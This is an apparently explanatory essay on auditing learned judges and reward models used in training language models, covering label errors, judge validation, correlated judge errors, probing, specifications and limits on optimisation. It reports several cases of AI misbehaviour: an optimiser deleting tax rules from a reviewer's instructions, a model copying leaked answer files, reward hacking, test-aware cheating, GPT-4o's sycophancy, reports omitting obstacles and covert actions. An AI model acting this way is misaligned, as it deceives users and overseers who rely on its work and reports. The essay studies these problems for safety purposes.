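Nobody asked people to relabel the pairs, and relabeling might not have settled whether the original labels were wrong. Annotators disagree often enough, as InstructGPT's contractors did, that a second annotator would overturn many labels that are not strictly mistakes. Song and colleagues found that three aligned language models rejected the recorded label on 73% to 83% of the confirmed errors, compared with about 37% of all pairs. We would expect this result if the labels were wrong, but also if language models share tastes that the annotators lacked, as the researchers acknowledge.

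Cleaning the training data had a small effect. Song and colleagues applied the same method to the 160,800 training pairs and used DPO to train a policy on several versions of the data. Accuracy on the repaired test set rose from 69.2% with the original data to 69.8% with the confirmed errors corrected. Deleting the flagged pairs without consulting an arbitrator did almost as well, at 69.7%. Deletion also raised accuracy by 3.5 points, or five pairs, on the 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini had reversed. Each figure comes from one full training run.

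An audit of this kind detects inconsistent labels, so it misses mistakes that the annotators made consistently. If they always preferred a confident reply with an invented detail, the label on each such pair would match those of its neighbours. Even among the training pairs that fitted their neighbours best, Gemini flagged 11% as faulty.

Sometimes a program corrupts a label that the annotator got right. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes contract-review systems in which one language model rewrites another's instructions to raise its score from a judge. The program that loaded the human labels marked a clause as acceptable whenever a certain phrase was missing from its metadata. One agreement lacked legally required tax clauses, and the annotator noted this in a comment, but the program labelled the agreement acceptable. When the reviewing model correctly reported the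 omission, the judge counted the report as a false alarm, and the optimising model then deleted the tax rules from the reviewer's instructions. Comparing the labels with the annotators' comments would have exposed the fault, and it takes much less work than relabelling.

### What a hundred readings can establish

Developers often validate a judge by reading a small sample of its verdicts. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Correctness* for a judge of search agents, policies that alternate between reasoning, searching and reading the results. The judge decides whether the reasoning after each search uses the retrieved passages faithfully. It is a 14-billion-parameter language model trained on 24,000 verdicts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

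One of the researchers labelled 100 examples by hand, and the judge agreed with 91 of the labels. If the examples are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for agreement is about 84% to 95%, which means an error rate of about 5% to 16%. Claude, the smaller judge's teacher, agreed with the researcher on 85 examples. The judge may have improved on its teacher, but a difference of six examples could also be due to chance.

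The judge's false-positive rate, which matters most for training, is even less certain. Only unfaithful examples can be used to estimate it, and the reported kappa of 0.82 implies that about half of the 100 were unfaithful. If the judge had wrongly accepted five of 50, its false-positive rate would be 10%, with an interval from 4% to 21%. The sample also came from an agent that had never trained against this judge. Zhou and colleagues then used the judge both to train a new agent and to measure that agent's faithfulness, which rose from 0.61 to 0.70 on average across seven sets of questions.

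A second measure, which needs no learned judge, helped to expose a fault in the training. A program checks whether the agent's short final answer matches the reference. Zhou and colleagues normally introduced the faithfulness reward after the first pass through the data. When they used it from the start, the judge's faithfulness score rose higher, to 0.77, but the share of correct answers fell from 44.7% to 43.3%, so selecting a policy by faithfulness alone would have favored the worse one. They attribute this result to the policy exploiting the reward. Three repeats of the normal procedure gave between 44.2% and 44.6% correct answers, so the drop looks real, though small.

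Small samples are even more misleading when developers tune the judge on them. Wahi adjusted a judge of software quality until its scores exactly matched senior engineers' scores on 12 of 15 code directories, or 80%. On the full set of 54, it matched the labels on 28, or 51.9%. If its verdicts on the first 15 didn't change, it matched only 16 of the other 39. Even without tuning, 12 matches out of 15 would be consistent with a true rate from 55% to 93%. The labels may also explain part of the drop, because people scored only the first 15 directories and a language model calibrated on those scores labelled the rest.

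Reading a judge's verdicts can reveal errors that an agreement rate doesn't show. In one directory, a program kept reserving memory in a busy loop without releasing it, and would eventually have crashed. The expert rated its robustness one out of five, but the judge gave it four and praised the conventional names. Wahi found other cases in which the judge rewarded tidy code despite serious defects. The judge's errors therefore leaned in one direction, and a policy could learn to exploit that.

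### A rare flaw in a long run

Suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains a flaw that the judge always accepts. The chance that a random sample of 300 answers contains no example of it is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{300} \approx 0.74.$$

Three in four audits of 300 answers would miss the flaw, but training will still reinforce it. A 300-step run like those of Lyu and colleagues produces 76,800 answers. At the original rate, about 77 of them would contain the flaw and be rewarded for it, and each reward makes the flaw more common. An auditor also has to recognise the flaw when it appears. If readers notice it only half the time, the chance of missing it in 300 answers rises to 86%.

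An auditor has to read about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of finding a flaw that occurs in one answer in 1,000. At ten minutes per answer, the time raters spent on each WebGPT comparison, that takes 500 hours. An auditor who reads 300 answers and doesn't find the flaw can conclude with 95% confidence only that it affects less than about 1% of all answers, or 768 answers in a run.

An auditor looking for rare flaws can do better by choosing which answers to read than by sampling at random. The auditor can start with answers that have unusually high scores, since training moves the policy towards them, and then read answers from late in a run, where an exploit should be more common than at the beginning. Neither choice gives an unbiased error rate. In their exposure audits, Lyu and colleagues went further and tested known patterns directly, which requires knowing what to look for.

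Developers can plant cases that expose errors instead of waiting for such cases to turn up. Wahi's set of 47 contract-review cases contained, by accident, one whose gold label listed an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No honest review would produce that answer, yet some runs passed all 47 cases. The reviewing model had found the expected answers in stored files and copied them. Without access to those files, it passed 32. Wahi now plants impossible cases on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. This method catches leaked answers, however they leaked, but it doesn't detect ordinary wrong answers that the judge accepts. To find those, a developer could mix answers with known faults, such as the invented café on the museum's roof, into the answers the judge scores during training and count how many it accepts.

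### Asking a second judge

Another judge can read far more answers than a person can, and developers can then inspect the cases on which the two disagree. How well this works depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. If each is wrong with probability $p$ and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, both are wrong with probability

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

If two judges each err in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases, and the second judge catches 90% of the first one's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 5.5% of cases, and the second judge catches only 45%. The correlation also reduces disagreements from 18% of cases to 9%, so a developer who took agreement as evidence of accuracy would trust the correlated pair more, even though it misses more errors.

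Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much language models' mistakes overlap. They started from a statistic called error consistency. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If this happens on 91%, the excess is nine points out of a possible 18, so their error consistency is 0.5. The researchers refined the statistic to use the probabilities the models assign to each answer option and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

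Nine models then judged the answers of 39 others to difficult questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering 14 subjects, without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. The effect extended beyond related models. Across all nine judges, the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84, and after allowing for the accuracy of the model being judged, it was between 0.35 and 0.65.

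Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the data covers only multiple-choice questions, so the trend may not hold for current models or for long answers. Faulty benchmark labels could also explain part of the trend. If a label is wrong, the better models will tend to give the same correct answer, which the statistic will count as a shared mistake.

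A second judge from a different developer therefore offers less protection than its separate origin suggests, but still more than a judge closely related to the first. But in the PPO experiments of Malik and colleagues, policies did best with judges that had started from the same model as the policy. Such a judge may provide good rewards but be poor at revealing errors. A developer can use it for training and an unrelated judge to check the results, ideally after measuring how often both are wrong on the same gold-labelled answers.

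### Correcting an average

Developers can use a few hundred gold labels to correct a judge's average. Suppose a verifier accepts 14% of 10,000 answers. People label 200 of those answers and find 20 correct. The verifier had accepted 28 of the same 200, which is four percentage points too many, so the corrected estimate of the share of correct answers is 10%. Prediction-powered inference uses this idea, combining many verdicts from the judge to reduce random error with a small number of trusted labels to remove the judge's bias.

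A related approach uses the judge's error rates. If it accepts a share $a$ of all answers, then

$$\text{share of right answers} = \frac{a - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}},$$

where FPR is the false-positive rate and TPR the share of right answers that the judge accepts. With rates of 5% and 95%, a judge that accepts 14% of answers implies that (0.14 − 0.05)/0.90, or 10%, are right. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both rates into a more elaborate estimate, and allows them to differ between kinds of output.

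These corrections work only while the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose the policy learns a phrase that raises the false-positive rate to 50%, while the share of right answers stays at 10%. The judge now accepts 54.5% of answers. If the error rates in the formula come from labels collected before training, the estimated share of right answers is 55%, and the exploit looks like progress. New gold labels for the trained policy's answers would correct the estimate.

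Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how much such methods can save. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can cut the number of gold labels needed by more than half. The simplest case shows where the limit comes from. Let every answer be right or wrong, let the judge's verdicts cost nothing, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between those verdicts and the gold labels. The best correction of this kind makes each gold label worth $1/(1-\rho^2)$ labels. For a policy that is right 90% of the time and a judge whose verdicts are also right 90% of the time, the result depends on which way the judge errs:

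| The judge's errors | $\rho^2$ | What 100 gold labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| All false rejections | 0.44 | 180 |
| Half of each | 0.20 | 125 |
| All false acceptances | 0 | 100 |

The first row is the best case. Its value approaches 200, the limit in the theorem, as both accuracies approach 100%. In the last row, the judge accepts every answer and so provides no information. Dorner and colleagues report that the savings in their experiments were smaller than the theory allows.

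The limit applies when developers evaluate a model at least as good as their best judge, as they must when the newest model is also the strongest. A judge that is much better than the policy can save more gold labels. In the verifier example, the policy is right 10% of the time and the verdicts are right 95% of the time, so $\rho^2$ is about 0.61 and each gold label is worth about two and a half labels used without the judge. All of these methods estimate an average, so they can show that 45 of 140 accepted answers are probably wrong, but not which ones.

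### Looking inside a preference model

A preference model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called a representation, before its final layer computes a score. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) froze several preference models and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from an answer's representation how humans had labelled the answer for one of six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity or verbosity. If the probe succeeds on new answers, the representation contains information about that quality.

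Probing a judge for each quality separately can expose gaps that an average hides. Probes on UltraRM-13B, a preference model, identified harmless answers only 54.5% of the time, compared with 78.1% for Llama-2-13B-Chat, an ordinary chat model of the same size. The two models had nearly the same average over all six qualities. A developer who saw this would hesitate to use UltraRM to train a policy to refuse dangerous requests.

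Five of the preference models score exactly 90.9% on complexity, which would be a strange coincidence unless their probes gave nearly every answer the same label. Huo and colleagues tried to balance the labels, but if most test answers do share a label, a probe could reach 90.9% from a representation that contains no information about complexity. Publishing the score from always guessing the same label beside each result would show whether the probes did any better.

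Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the judge uses what its representation contains. Suppose the representation has two numbers, one for correctness and one for length, and the final layer multiplies them by 0.1 and 1 before adding them. A short true answer with the values 1 and 1 scores 1.1, while a long false one with the values 0 and 3 scores 3.0. A probe would recover correctness without error, but the judge would still score the false answer higher. To find out what affects the score, a developer has to change the input or the representation and see whether the score changes. For a grounded preference model, a simple test is to keep the answer fixed and swap in a document that contradicts it. If the score barely changes, the model isn't using the document.

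A developer can also search for text that a judge overrates. Scoring every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 as if it were a complete answer is quick, and the highest-scoring tokens may include words that the judge favours whatever the question. Longer answers are too numerous to score this way, because the vocabulary allows $10^{50}$ sequences of ten tokens, so the search by Kwa and colleagues could not rule out a dangerous sequence.

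### Verdicts with a passage attached

A judge that cites the passage behind its verdict should be easier to check. If it marks "The museum closes at six on Sundays" as supported and cites the line about weekday hours, a reader can quickly see the mistake. A citation helps less when the judge abstains, since no single passage can confirm that an abstention is right, or when the source later retracts the cited line.

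Readers may also trust a citation too much. GopherCite's raters accepted the answer about firemen even though they could see the quotation. They were checking a policy's answers rather than a judge's verdicts, but both tasks involve comparing a claim with a passage.

A judge's stated reasons may also not be what led to its verdict. Wahi's code judge originally gave its score before its explanation, and four rounds of rewriting the criteria failed to improve its agreement with the reference labels. When Wahi changed only the order, putting the explanation first, exact matches rose from 23 to 28 of the 54 directories. This is a small gain from a single run, but it fits the suspicion that an explanation written after a score mostly justifies it. A passage chosen after the verdict could likewise be only a justification, and would then mislead a reader who took it for the judge's evidence.

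An experiment could measure how much the cited passages help. Researchers would show two groups of readers verdicts that experts had already checked, some of them wrong, and give only one group the passages. They would count how many wrong verdicts each group caught and how many correct ones it overturned, and record how long the work took. People would have to do the scoring, which is not always the case in this field. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of what a language-model judge must be shown to detect a fault, used a small language model to decide whether the judge's criticism pointed at the right segment, and no human audited any of its scoring decisions.

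## Does alignment depend on judges that cannot be checked?

Audits catch a judge's common errors but often miss rare ones, and training can make a rare error common. Since so much training relies on learned judges, these findings suggest a pessimistic argument about alignment as a whole:

1. For qualities that no rule can check, such as helpfulness, the training signal comes from learned judges.
2. Policies learn the systematic errors of the judges that train them.
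3. Developers cannot reliably find the errors that matter before training.
4. No other training signal avoids the problem.

If all four premises hold, aligned policies inherit errors that nobody has seen.

This reasoning has a gap, because a policy that has learned an error will make it often, and frequent errors are usually easy to find. The argument therefore holds only if some errors go unnoticed even after they become common. OpenAI released a model with something close to such an error in April 2025.

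### The signals behind an update to ChatGPT

The update was to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version's responses were aimed at pleasing users, through flattery but also by validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the system prompt on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

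OpenAI trains such models with rewards from several sources. The rewards reflect, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had said that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

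Neither account explains how the ratings became a reward. Users rate answers they have seen, while reinforcement learning keeps producing new ones, so a model that predicts ratings was probably involved. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* is more explicit, describing the graders in OpenAI's training as language models that read transcripts and produce scores, which inform the reward. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its guidelines include tuning graders to penalise models that exploit their tests, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's training therefore relies on learned judges, and the company expects them to help prevent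 exploitation as well as reward good work.

When several judges decide the outcome together, whether their errors cancel depends on how their scores are weighted. If one judge overrates flattery and another penalises it, the errors may cancel, as they apparently did at OpenAI before April. But suppose the main judge scores a candid reply one point above a flattering one, and a model of user ratings scores the flattering reply 1.5 points above the candid one. If the ratings count half as much as the main judge, the candid reply leads by 0.25. If they count 0.8 times as much, the flattering reply leads by 0.2.

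With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the exact solution to the training objective turns these small leads into large ones. If the starting model wrote both replies equally often, the best policy would write the candid reply about 148 ($e^{5}$) times as often as the flattering one under the first weighting, and the flattering reply about 55 ($e^{4}$) times as often as the candid one under the second. Neither judge has become less accurate, so auditing each one separately would reveal nothing new. OpenAI reports that the candidate changes had looked beneficial individually.

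Developers can also reduce the need for judgement by splitting a vague quality into specific criteria, as *DR Tulu* did for research reports. This makes each decision easier, but a language model still judged whether each report met each criterion. The premise that learned judges supply the signal holds despite both objections if it refers to a weighted combination of judges and other signals.

### Which errors a policy learns

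The premise that policies learn their judges' systematic errors is too strong. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, policies exploited their judges in only a third of the main runs, and all of those runs used hard problems. The argument requires only the weaker premise that a policy learns a systematic error if it already produces the rewarded behaviour often enough. Language models write flattering and overconfident text without anyone deliberately inducing it, so the weaker premise covers the errors that worry people most.

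Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, recently measured how often models get a high score by exploiting gaps in an evaluation instead of doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, relaying a TechCrunch report, gives a rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI trains with automated graders, so such a low rate would be surprising if training always taught a policy to exploit its judges. The rate isn't typical of the industry, though. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited the evaluation 62.8% of the time.

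A model may also take fewer shortcuts when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to take a shortcut. The model did so in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison uses one environment, chosen because the model cheats there. Still, the result suggests that a recognisable test could understate how often a model takes shortcuts elsewhere.

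Such tests also cover only part of the premise. They count cases in which a model avoids doing a task. A sycophantic reply does the task, but in a way that raters like too much, so Gray Swan's figures would be the same whether or not a model had learned to flatter.

The premise may apply more strongly to newer models than the exploitation experiments suggest. Lyu and colleagues' policy almost never wrote the exploitable patterns on its own, so the researchers had to plant them. OpenAI has since observed an increase in what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about feedback or oversight that is not part of its assigned task. OpenAI notes that metagaming is not harmful in itself. But a policy that thinks about how a judge will score its answer might try exploits that it would rarely produce by chance. Those exploits would then appear more often without researchers planting them. The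 size of this effect has yet to be measured.

### Common but unmeasured

Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, the model generally did well on the company's standard tests, including those on behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test in the release process measured it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and released the update.

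The flattery can't have been rare, since OpenAI judged within two days of the full release that the model was not behaving as intended. It wasn't caught before then because the tests didn't measure it and the user trial had the same weakness as the new reward. OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one measure in such trials. If users tend to approve of agreeable answers, a policy trained on their approval will do well in a trial that measures approval. Two learned judges with correlated errors can mislead a developer in the same way, though in this case the second judge was a group of people.

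This fills the gap in the argument but weakens the conclusion, because people had seen the error and some had reported it. A more accurate conclusion is that policies can inherit errors that nobody has measured.

A developer might reply that errors don't need to be found before training, or even before release, if they can be corrected later. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic model within days and then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a similar sequence with a model built for long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, improved the training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Testing also sometimes works as intended. OpenAI's document on GPT-6.2,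 quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the company found the models less resistant to attempts to bypass their safeguards and changed when the models refuse high-risk requests.

Developers can correct errors later only if someone notices them. The same document reports that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A tester who knows about an obstacle can check whether the report mentions it, but a user who delegated the task for lack of time has no reason to doubt a reassuring report. The premise that developers can't find the important errors beforehand is therefore false for many errors, but it remains plausible for errors that please or reassure the answer's only reader.

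### Rules and raters

A fixed rule does not become less accurate as the policy's style changes, but it can still be wrong. *CTRL-RAG* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes two rules that developers use to reward answers based on retrieved documents. One gives a point if the reference answer appears word for word in the response, so if the reference is "four", the response "Either four or six" earns the point. The other scores the response by the share of required documents it cites. It doesn't penalize unnecessary citations, so a policy that cites every document gets full marks.

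Anyone who reads these rules can find such flaws in a few minutes without looking at any answers. This is an advantage over a neural network with millions of parameters, and it makes rules an exception to the premise that every signal has the same problem, but only for qualities that rules can check. A developer can repair the citation rule by subtracting points for unnecessary citations, but can't write a comparable rule for whether advice is sensible.

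People can judge advice, but they make systematic errors. GopherCite's raters accepted claims that they apparently knew to be false, and annotators in the study by Findeis and colleagues sometimes chose the factually wrong answer from a pair. Training can make the raters' task harder. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge answers to programming problems and to questions about long passages. After training with human feedback, the model's answers convinced people more often but were not correct more often, and people accepted more of the wrong ones.

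With an hour and a debugger, a rater will catch some of these errors that they would miss in five minutes. But nobody can spend an hour on each of the hundreds of thousands of answers in a training run, so experts have to judge a small sample, and a learned judge has to generalise from it. Better human labels would improve the learned judge, but training would still need one.

### A reward from the policy's own probabilities

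*CTRL-RAG*, by researchers at the Chinese company Ant Group, tries to avoid using a separate judge. It compares the probability the policy assigns to its own answer with and without the supporting documents. If removing a document makes the answer much less probable, the policy presumably relied on that document.

Let $S(y \mid \mathcal{D})$ be the logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to answer $y$ when it has the question and all the documents $\mathcal{D}$. The method removes each supporting document in turn, finds the one whose removal hurts most, and calculates

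$$\mathcal{E}(y) = S(y \mid \mathcal{D}) - \min_{d \in \mathcal{D}^{+}} S(y \mid \mathcal{D} \setminus \{d\}), \qquad R(y) = \begin{cases} \mathcal{E}(y)/\sqrt{T} & \text{if } \mathcal{E}(y) > 1, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\mathcal{D}^{+}$ is the set of supporting documents and $T$ is the answer's length in tokens. Suppose the eight-token answer "It closes at four on Sundays" has a log-probability of −2 with the museum's passage and −7 without it. Then $\mathcal{E}$ is 5 and the reward is about 1.8. An answer that the policy could have given from memory would have nearly the same probability either way and earn nothing.

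Without a length correction, the policy soon learned to write long, repetitive answers that reached the maximum length. Dividing by $T$ kept the length constant but impeded learning, so Tan and colleagues divided by $\sqrt{T}$ instead. This still favours longer answers when every token depends equally on the document. If the policy answers the museum question by copying 32 tokens of the passage, each contributing as much as the tokens in the short answer did, $\mathcal{E}$ rises to 20 and the reward to 3.5. In their runs, answers grew at first and then stabilised in length, perhaps because text that repeats an earlier part of the answer is predictable without the document.

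The reward also measures only how much an answer relies on a document, which doesn't show that the document supports it. If the policy misreads the passage and answers "six", the weekday closing time, that answer too may be far more probable with the passage than without it. Tan and colleagues describe a related problem, "faithfully wrong" responses, in which the policy accurately extracts information from an erroneous document. To address this, they multiply the reward by the rule that looks for the reference answer, after rescaling it to between 0 and 1. The method already needs labels that mark which documents support the answer, and this remedy means it needs reference answers as well.

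They tested the rewards on PRGB, a benchmark that uses placeholders to stop models from answering from memory. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Policy | Reference-answer rule | Policy's own probabilities | Both multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 86.7 | 88.1 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 76.6 | 76.6 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 85.9 | 89.5 | 88.9 |
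| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 76.7 | 78.7 | 79.3 |

Tan and colleagues state that their reward beat the alternatives by more than three points in every comparison on this benchmark. But it beat the reference-answer rule by that much for only one of the four policies, and tied with it for another. The combined reward beat the rule in every comparison, by one to three points, so the policy's own probabilities probably add some information.

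Training worked only without the KL penalty. With coefficients from 0.01 to 0.05, it collapsed within 20 steps into falling rewards, garbled text or repetition. The researchers explain that the reward encourages the policy to become more confident in its answers, while the penalty discourages that change. A developer who uses this reward therefore gives up one of the main protections against over-optimisation.

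Every signal has errors, and in that sense the premise that no other signal avoids the problem is right, but different signals can have different errors. The reference-answer rule accepts "Either four or six" whether or not the policy used the passage, and the policy's own probabilities can reward a misreading that the rule rejects. Combining the two works better because an answer must pass both. Developers have found combinations like this for tasks with a document and a reference answer, which leaves the question of what they can use for other tasks.

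### What could take the document's place

Readers can check the claim that the River Welland's water is 15 degrees at its mouth against a document that is independent of the policy and the judge. If two readers disagree about the judge's verdict, they can open the document. Much of the advantage of a grounded preference model comes from this check, which is possible only where a suitable text exists.

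A record of what the model did can sometimes be used to check judgments of its honesty. When peralice read Fable 5.2's solutions, some runs that the grader had marked as cheating looked honest at first. But the code confirmed the grader's verdicts, because the model had used slightly different numbers from those it claimed, and the difference mattered. Similarly, a judge with a log of failed attempts can check whether a report mentions them. Developers could therefore ground some kinds of honesty as they ground answers about opening hours.

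It isn't possible to tell from a log whether a model believes what it writes. The closest thing to evidence is often the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. But The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines recommend hiding this reasoning from automated graders. If the reward depended on the chain of thought, the model could learn to write harmless-looking reasoning, and monitors that read it for signs of misbehaviour would lose their value. The best evidence about a model's honesty therefore has to be kept out of its training signal. This is difficult in practice, and graders in some of OpenAI's training runs accidentally had access to the chain of thought. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence on whether this had done damage.

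A judge usually has to score a reply for harmlessness before the facts that would show whether it did harm are available. Suppose a user describes a plan to put their savings into a friend's restaurant, and the policy tells them to trust their instincts. The reply contains no false claim that a search could expose. Whether it does harm depends on the restaurant, the user's finances and what they would otherwise have done, none of which the judge knows when it scores the reply. A document about restaurant failures would help the judge assess the risk, but it wouldn't establish how firmly a good adviser should object.

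### Quoting a rule and applying it

A written specification, like the principles in Constitutional AI, is the obvious substitute for the missing document. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in 2024, trains the policy to reason about written safety rules before it responds. Its original version also gave the rules to the judge that scored the answers. OpenAI has used the method for models such as o3 and o4-mini.

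OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo Research to measure covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. Training versions of o3 and o4-mini to reason about a specification that forbids such behaviour reduced the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The tests measured what the models did, so the models had learned more than how to recite the rules. But rare serious failures remained, and OpenAI warns that the models may also have become better at recognising tests.

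Unlike a document about a river, a specification states what should happen, and the facts of the case come from elsewhere. Suppose one rule is "Do not praise work beyond its merits." A user shares a short story and asks whether it is ready for a publisher, and the policy calls it superb. The judge can quote and explain the rule perfectly, but to apply it, the judge has to decide how good the story is, and the specification contains nothing about that. A judge that overrates fluent clichés will approve the reply and cite the rule in support.

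A reader can easily find quoting errors by comparing the quotation with the text, but finding errors of application requires judging the case independently. The sycophancy episode shows how far a trained model can depart from a written rule. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and following it was one of the qualities OpenAI considered in its rewards, yet training still produced a sycophantic model.

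Rules can also conflict. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that a later version of the document is organised around five values, including minimising harm, honesty and fidelity to what people intend, which often favour different answers. He complains that in many of the new examples several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do when the considerations conflict. They would also test a judge poorly, since it could answer correctly by following any one of the values.

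Developers can test separately whether a judge uses a specification and whether it applies it well. They can test the first by reversing the relevant rule while keeping the answer fixed. A judge that gives the same verdict is relying on preferences from its own training. They can test the second by keeping the rule and changing the one fact that should decide the case. For example, if a reply praises a user's polished story, they can substitute a clumsy story and leave the praise unchanged. A judge that only matches the wording of the rule to the wording of the reply will give both cases the same score. This second test needs gold labels from people who can tell a good story from a bad one, and those people will disagree on close cases.

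Even so, a specification helps, because it turns part of what was hidden in a preference model's parameters into text that outsiders can read and criticise. A developer who dislikes a rule can rewrite it. A specification works best for precise rules whose conditions are easy to verify, much as grounding works best for plain facts.

### When an imperfect judge is good enough

Flawed judges fall short of perfection, the standard applied so far, but training against them has done well compared with a developer's alternatives, such as releasing the policy untrained. For example, training against Roit and colleagues' entailment classifier doubled the share of supported summaries, even though the classifier missed many errors.

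Gao and colleagues' curves support the same conclusion, since true quality rises before it falls. A developer who stops training early gets much of the benefit and avoids most of the damage. The judge only has to be right about the kinds of answer the policy will produce before training stops.

Limits on optimisation can even protect against errors that nobody knows about. Suppose the starting model shows some flaw in a share $p$ of its answers, and the judge always ranks a flawed answer first. Best-of-n selection then shows the user a flawed answer with probability

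$$1 - (1-p)^n \le np.$$

If the flaw appears in one answer in 1,000, best-of-four raises its rate to at most 0.4%, and best-of-64 to at most 6.2%. These limits hold even if the developer doesn't know what the flaw is and has never audited the judge. They are the best answer to the pessimistic argument, because they restrict how common each unseen error can become even though policies do inherit such errors.

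The ceiling depends on how the developer limits optimisation. For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, a limit on the KL divergence $D$ allows the flaw to reach any rate $q$ that satisfies

$$q \log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} \le D.$$

Best-of-64 has a divergence of about 3.2. A trained policy with the same divergence could show the flaw in up to about 56% of its answers, nine times the rate under best-of-64. At a divergence of 0.1, the maximum is just under 4%. Training may not reach these maxima, but a developer who wants a guarantee must keep the divergence very low, which also limits how much the policy can improve.

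Repetition weakens the guarantee further. If a developer trains a model to reproduce its best-of-four answers, then repeats this with the new model, the flaw can grow from 0.1% to 64% of answers in five rounds. Going back to the original model before each round would prevent this. OpenAI says it starts training from a pre-trained model, which may have the same effect, but some of the responses the model then learns to imitate come from existing models and could carry over their flaws.

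A policy also has to move a long way from its starting point to learn difficult mathematics or week-long programming tasks, and some of that work omits the KL penalty, as *CTRL-RAG* did for a different reason. If the same training run also teaches the policy how to treat users, its judges of helpfulness and honesty have to score answers far from any they were tested on. Developers could train the two kinds of behaviour separately, with a tight limit on how far the policy can move in the stage that relies on learned judges. But the GPT-4o update shows that a change intended to be small isn't necessarily safe, because OpenAI had expected it to be fairly subtle.

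Low error rates are also less reassuring when a single error can do great harm. A 0.4% rate is tolerable for clumsy summaries but not for serious sabotage. OpenAI doesn't claim that training alone can meet a standard that strict. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it states that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research, and that it therefore relies heavily on security and on sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what a model can reach. These measures can contain a model that tries to break into other systems, but they don't protect against a flattering answer or a report that omits an obstacle, because that harm comes from a person reading and believing the text.
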